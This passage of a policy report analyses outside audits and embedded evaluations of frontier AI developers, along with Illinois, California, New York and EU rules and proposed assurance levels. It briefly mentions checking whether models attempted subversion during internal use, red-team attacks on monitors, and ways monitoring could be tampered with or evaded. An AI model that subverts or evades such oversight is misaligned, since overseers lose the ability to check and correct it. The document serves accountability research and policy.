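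OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

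The reply is only partly convincing. There was no agreed industry standard, but OpenAI could have copied the conditions the AI Evaluator Forum had published two months earlier or the broader terms Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

One advantage of narrow assignments is that they give assessors a claim they can test. Six people might be able to test the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" in four months, but not the claim that "OpenAI is safe." However, the July attack followed warnings that different people had seen in different parts of the company and had not connected. An assessor limited to one set of records might not have connected them either.

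### What independence the reviewers have

The table applies the four questions about independence to these arrangements. "Not announced" means that press accounts of the agreements give no payment terms.

| Review | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Own judgement first? | If the reviewer disagrees | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's reports, 2025–26 | No fee, but free model use | Unredacted reports and some internal evidence | No, it starts from Anthropic's argument | Publishes its criticism, within confidentiality limits | No |
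| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | No fee for METR | Code, documents and some staff | Yes, through their own attacks | Published a summary that OpenAI could redact | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | No fee, but free model use | Nearly what risk staff see | Possible | Publishes, and can dispute redactions | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | Material for one chapter | No, it starts from the chapter | Needs approval to publish | No |
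| Apollo at OpenAI | Not announced | Selected models, records and approved staff | Partly, by testing set claims | Publishes, and can explain the effect of redactions | No |
| METR at OpenAI | No fee, but free model use | Records and versions of one training run | Yes, within that run | Publishes after redactions | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not announced | OpenAI's alignment tests | No, it starts from those tests | Publishes after redactions | No |
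| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Model internals during training | Yes, through its own analysis | Tells OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings | No |

METR is funded by donations and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive a dispute with any one developer. It would still lose its access to that developer, which donors can't replace. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer, but this rule doesn't protect against pressure on Apollo as a whole.

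None of the announced terms lets a reviewer stop a release. There also appears to be no public case of a developer cancelling or delaying a release because of an outside review, although companies may have made changes before a launch without saying so. The known results are that Anthropic corrected parts of its reports and that OpenAI says it fixed its monitors. By early December, the November agreements had apparently produced no public reports, and Apollo's four months run until about March 2027.

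A veto would also give developers more reason to choose lenient evaluators and restrict what they see, and it would put a small non-profit under enormous pressure before every launch. Direct access to the board, which the AI Evaluator Forum has requested, could achieve part of the same purpose. OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision to release a model, so an evaluator who could bring it a serious objection in time might get a launch stopped without a veto. The evaluator would have to finish before the launch, however, and most of the reviews of Anthropic's reports came out weeks or months after the models were released.

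## Laws and proposals for independent checks

So far, outside reviewers have examined AI developers' safety decisions only when the developers allowed it. In 2028, Illinois will start requiring the largest companies to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York require less, and several proposals would go further than Illinois.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident, for example by helping someone make a biological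 weapon.

The auditor checks whether the company has met these duties and can see everything reasonably necessary to do so, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read the material on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must report material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for those controls enough power. An auditor could therefore report that a safety officer signs release decisions but can't realistically refuse to.

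This audit mostly checks procedural compliance. The company writes its own framework, so an auditor may have to give a clean report to a company that followed a weak one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that under California's law, a company could say it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's law closely follows the structure of California's, so the objection largely applies there too.

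The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks compliance with this ban. If a company claims that its model can't help a beginner make a weapon, the auditor may therefore have to assess whether the evidence supports the claim. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an auditor could stop after finding that executives had reasonable grounds for the claim.

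The audit will usually come too late to affect a release. A yearly report could cover several models that customers already use, and some that the company has since replaced. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and it only has to give state officials the redacted version. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, these maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue.

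### California and New York

California nearly required such audits first. One version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, included a yearly audit of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law doesn't require an audit. Developers must publish a report before deploying a frontier model, and according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the report describes the role of any third-party evaluators. Developers that used no third-party evaluators can say so in the report.

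New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit either. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audit. Another New York bill, S10373, would add an outside verifier. In the text Smith Moses reproduces, the verifier publishes the summary, and officials can inspect the unredacted report on request. Both provisions are better than those in Illinois, where the company publishes the summary and can withhold parts of the report from officials.

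In September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI verifiers and auditors. The first, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The second, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. Neither law appears to require developers to hire a verifier or auditor, but they would make it easier for California to impose that requirement later.

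Legislators weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. It also prohibits relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity, but an auditor who hopes to join a company after auditing it still has a reason to please it during the audit.

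### The European code and the White House Accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to an independent check before release. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when judging the risk.

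The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. Under the code, the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

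The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. The companies also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep this promise without letting outsiders examine a particular release before launch.

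### Proposals for a stronger federal check

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed independent audits for large developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), licensed verifiers would continuously assess whether the largest developers' safeguards and governance reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Illinois audit mostly avoids such judgements of substance. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could bring a fine ten times the Illinois maximum for a single repeat violation.

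Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a binding check on frontier models. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compares these models to aircraft and argues that the release of unsafe ones should be "blocked or reversed". Qualified third parties would test them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His proposal is based on the FAA, so a government agency would presumably have the power to block a release. The 737 MAX case suggests that such an agency also needs its own access to the evidence.

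| Law or proposal | When the outside check happens | What the outsider examines | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, usually after release | Mainly whether the company followed its own framework | Published findings and possible fines |
| California SB 53 | No check required | Nothing, unless the company invites someone | No set effect |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No check required | Whatever an audit covers, if someone orders one | No set effect on a release |
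| New York RAISE Act | No check required | Nothing, unless the company invites someone | No set effect |
| EU code of practice | Before release, with two exceptions | The model itself | The company must consider it but makes the decision |
| White House Accord | No fixed point | Safety practices | No legal effect |
| Obernolte and Trahan's bill | Continuously | Whether safeguards reduce risk enough | Possible fines |

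### What an outsider could conclude from an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. An audit could involve three weeks of tests or three years inside a company's systems. A high level means that the auditor has strong grounds for the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that the company's safeguards are very poor.

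| Level | Time and access | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing one system from outside with some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | The company may not do what its documents say, or better testers might get more out of the model |
| 2, moderate | At least several months, with internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The auditor repeated some of the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | There may be problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or deliberate concealment |
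| 3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | The company is very unlikely to have hidden a major training run or safety gap | The company may have tampered with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with checks on hardware and surprise inspections | The claim holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Someone may have found a completely new way to evade the checks |

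Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When the proposal came out in January 2026, auditors couldn't yet work at levels 3 and 4. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, with prompt investment, level 3 would become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, though both dates were very uncertain. METR's work inside Anthropic, with broad but incomplete access, seems closest to level 2.

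For release decisions, the biggest improvement is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 auditor can find out afterwards whether a company followed its release rules. Level 3 auditors review major training runs, deployments and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, so they could object in time. They must also be paid by someone other than the audited company, as in the Gujarat experiment.

An audit's conclusions would come with conditions and expire when these no longer hold. If an auditor approves a model with a certain filter and the company replaces the filter a week later, customers should no longer rely on the audit. This suits frontier models, which change quickly.

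A level 1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though these figures are rough. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first skipped audit would therefore roughly equal the cost of a level 2 audit. The compliance audit that Illinois requires may be cheaper, and skipping it would be embarrassing, but a fine this size gives a large company little financial reason to pay for a thorough one.

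Nobody has yet shown that auditors at each level of the scale would catch what they are supposed to. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that would gain business or influence from such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. A trial with planted defects, like those in the nursing experiments, would show whether a level 2 team finds several times as much as a level 1 team.

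### Reviewing whether a company follows its own rules

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more modest check, in which an outside reviewer would assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework is good enough, which is left to a separate "adequacy review".

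A company first has to choose a reviewer. Large accounting firms know how to run audits and protect client information, while evaluation organisations such as METR understand the models. The company could also choose a law firm, consultant or security auditor. The most ambitious option combines a large accounting firm with specialists in the relevant dangers. The specialists are useful because an accountant can confirm that a test took place but may not notice that the testers tried too few attacks.

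The reviewer can look at four kinds of information:

- structural, such as organisation charts and published policies
- procedural, such as internal reports
- operational, such as interviews about what staff really do
- technical, such as code and monitoring systems

A review with limited resources might cover only the first kind. It would establish that the company has a committee, but not whether the committee read the test results.

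A reviewer can assess compliance against the framework as written, turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check those, or rate how mature each process is. A reviewer using the framework as written would struggle to find a company in breach of a vague promise such as "appropriate testing before deployment". A specific control might instead require a dated test log for the exact version released, signed by someone outside the launch team. The reviewer could then check whether the logs exist for a sample of ten releases. Maturity ratings help track progress but make it harder to say whether the company broke a promise.

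Homewood and colleagues also ask what should happen if the reviewer finds a breach. In the minimal version, the company carries on as before, while in the comprehensive version it delays certain development or deployment steps until it complies in key areas. But the reviews would take place every 12 months, so a breach affecting a release would probably be discovered long after the release. Reviews triggered by events such as major releases would suit release decisions better.

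### Auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote the compliance proposal, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that companies need a permanent internal team to evaluate whether their risk management works and report directly to the board. Such a team could uncover ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

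The board would then hear about a launch from someone other than the executives who want it. Internal auditors could also start work months before the release, and the company would not have to show its secrets to outsiders. But Schuett accepts that an audit team would slow some work down, that senior managers could capture it, and that it would be useful only if its members could recognise bad practice. The experience of NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident is a good reason to take the risk of capture seriously. The board should therefore control the auditors' budget, pay and dismissal, and the auditors should have no part in preparing the release.

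### What experts have said

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports the best-known survey on these questions, which Schuett and colleagues carried out in 2023, when few companies had safety frameworks. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Of those, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that leading AI companies should commission third-party audits of their models. The same share supported risk assessments before deployment.

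Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts, including specialists in critical infrastructure, weapons and discrimination, for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Third-party audits before deployment were among the three most popular of 27 measures. More than 60% of the experts agreed such audits would be effective in each of four areas of risk, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures.

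The later survey's question was whether audits would work, and people can favour audits without being sure they would, so its lower figure doesn't mean support had fallen. Both groups of respondents were also small and included many people who study AI risks for a living. Most importantly, the answers predate the Illinois law and the embedded reviews of 2026. No newer survey of similar scope appears to cover experts' views on them.

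### The case against mandatory checks

The most obvious drawback of independent checks is delay. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four, so it reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Waiting the other 16 days could have delayed the launch by about three weeks, which is a long time for a company that planned another version a month later.

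Evaluators can avoid much of this delay by preparing their tests and trying them on earlier versions while the company is still training the model. A legal requirement would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would fall less far behind by waiting, although foreign rivals might not have to wait.

Outside reviewers can also leak secrets or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count doesn't show the risk per review, which also depends on how often outsiders worked with such companies without trouble. Companies can require on-site reading, log every file that reviewers open and give each reviewer only part of the material. But dividing the material too finely would recreate the problem of scattered warnings that OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack, so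 at least one trusted reviewer should see all of it.

In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacks standards, resources and rules for auditors' conduct. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Requiring audits too early could push developers towards firms that can produce an audit report without knowing how to test a model.

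This objection supports starting with the largest developers more than it supports waiting. If ten companies each needed a team of six, that would be 60 people, which would be difficult but not impossible to find. Illinois also gave the industry about 18 months' notice, and auditors have little reason to hire and train people until they expect customers. However, if the same few organisations review every developer, they could miss the same danger at all of them.

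Reviewers may also go easy on a company they depend on. Illinois bans financial stakes and fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays them and can hire someone else next year. Auditors in Gujarat had similar formal safeguards and still falsified readings. NPR reports that Accenture, which is to evaluate Anthropic from the inside, also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of these companies' employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the right expertise will probably have met before.

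Financial pressure on evaluators is easier to reduce than personal connections, which nobody can remove entirely in such a small field. Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 include government or pooled funding for evaluators. A public agency could also assign the reviewer to the company. Neither Illinois nor California requires either arrangement, but both states have conflict-of-interest rules that a future law could build on.

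The last objection is that a second check makes it unclear who is responsible. An executive may approve a doubtful release because the auditor found nothing wrong, while the auditor assumes that the executive has considered everything outside the audit. Legal protection for certified developers could make this worse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have made a developer immune from civil claims if a private organisation had certified its model. A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and legislators eventually dropped that too.

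Dropping legal protection for certified companies was right. It would encourage more companies to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. It is better to keep the developer fully responsible for the release and make the auditor responsible for the accuracy of the audit report. The executive who approves the release should also have to answer each of the auditor's objections in writing.

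### Advice, public dissent or a veto

How these objections apply depends on the reviewer's power. A right of public dissent falls between private advice and a veto. The reviewer can publish an objection before the release, but the company can still go ahead.

| Concern | Advisory review | Public dissent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Little, because the company can go ahead at once | A fixed waiting period | No limit, unless there is a deadline or an appeal |
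| Leaks | Findings can stay inside the company | Needs rules on what the reviewer may publish | Findings can stay confidential |
| Few qualified reviewers | A mistaken objection costs little | Others can criticise a mistaken objection | A mistaken refusal is expensive |
| Dependence on the client | The company can quietly ignore or replace a critic | Outsiders can see if the company replaces a critic | The company has the strongest reason to choose someone lenient |
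| Responsibility | Clearly the approver's | Clearly the approver's, with an objection on record | Partly the reviewer's |

Public dissent seems best for disputes about how to interpret the evidence. Three weeks' notice would give the board, customers and regulators time to react, and a mistaken objection would do limited harm. When METR found Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 too weak, it could have used a right to dissent publicly without holding back a model that was probably safe. But dissent does little if none of its readers can put pressure on the company, or if the reviewer has to remove the most alarming details.

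A veto is easier to justify for questions with clear answers. A reviewer could block a release if the company hasn't run a test that its framework requires, if the deployed filter isn't the one that testers examined, or if the reviewer can't access the evidence. Disagreements on these points should rarely last long, and the company can end the delay by fixing the problem. A wider veto over a model's overall safety needs more protection against mistakes and pressure, so it should probably belong to a public agency with its own experts and an appeals process.
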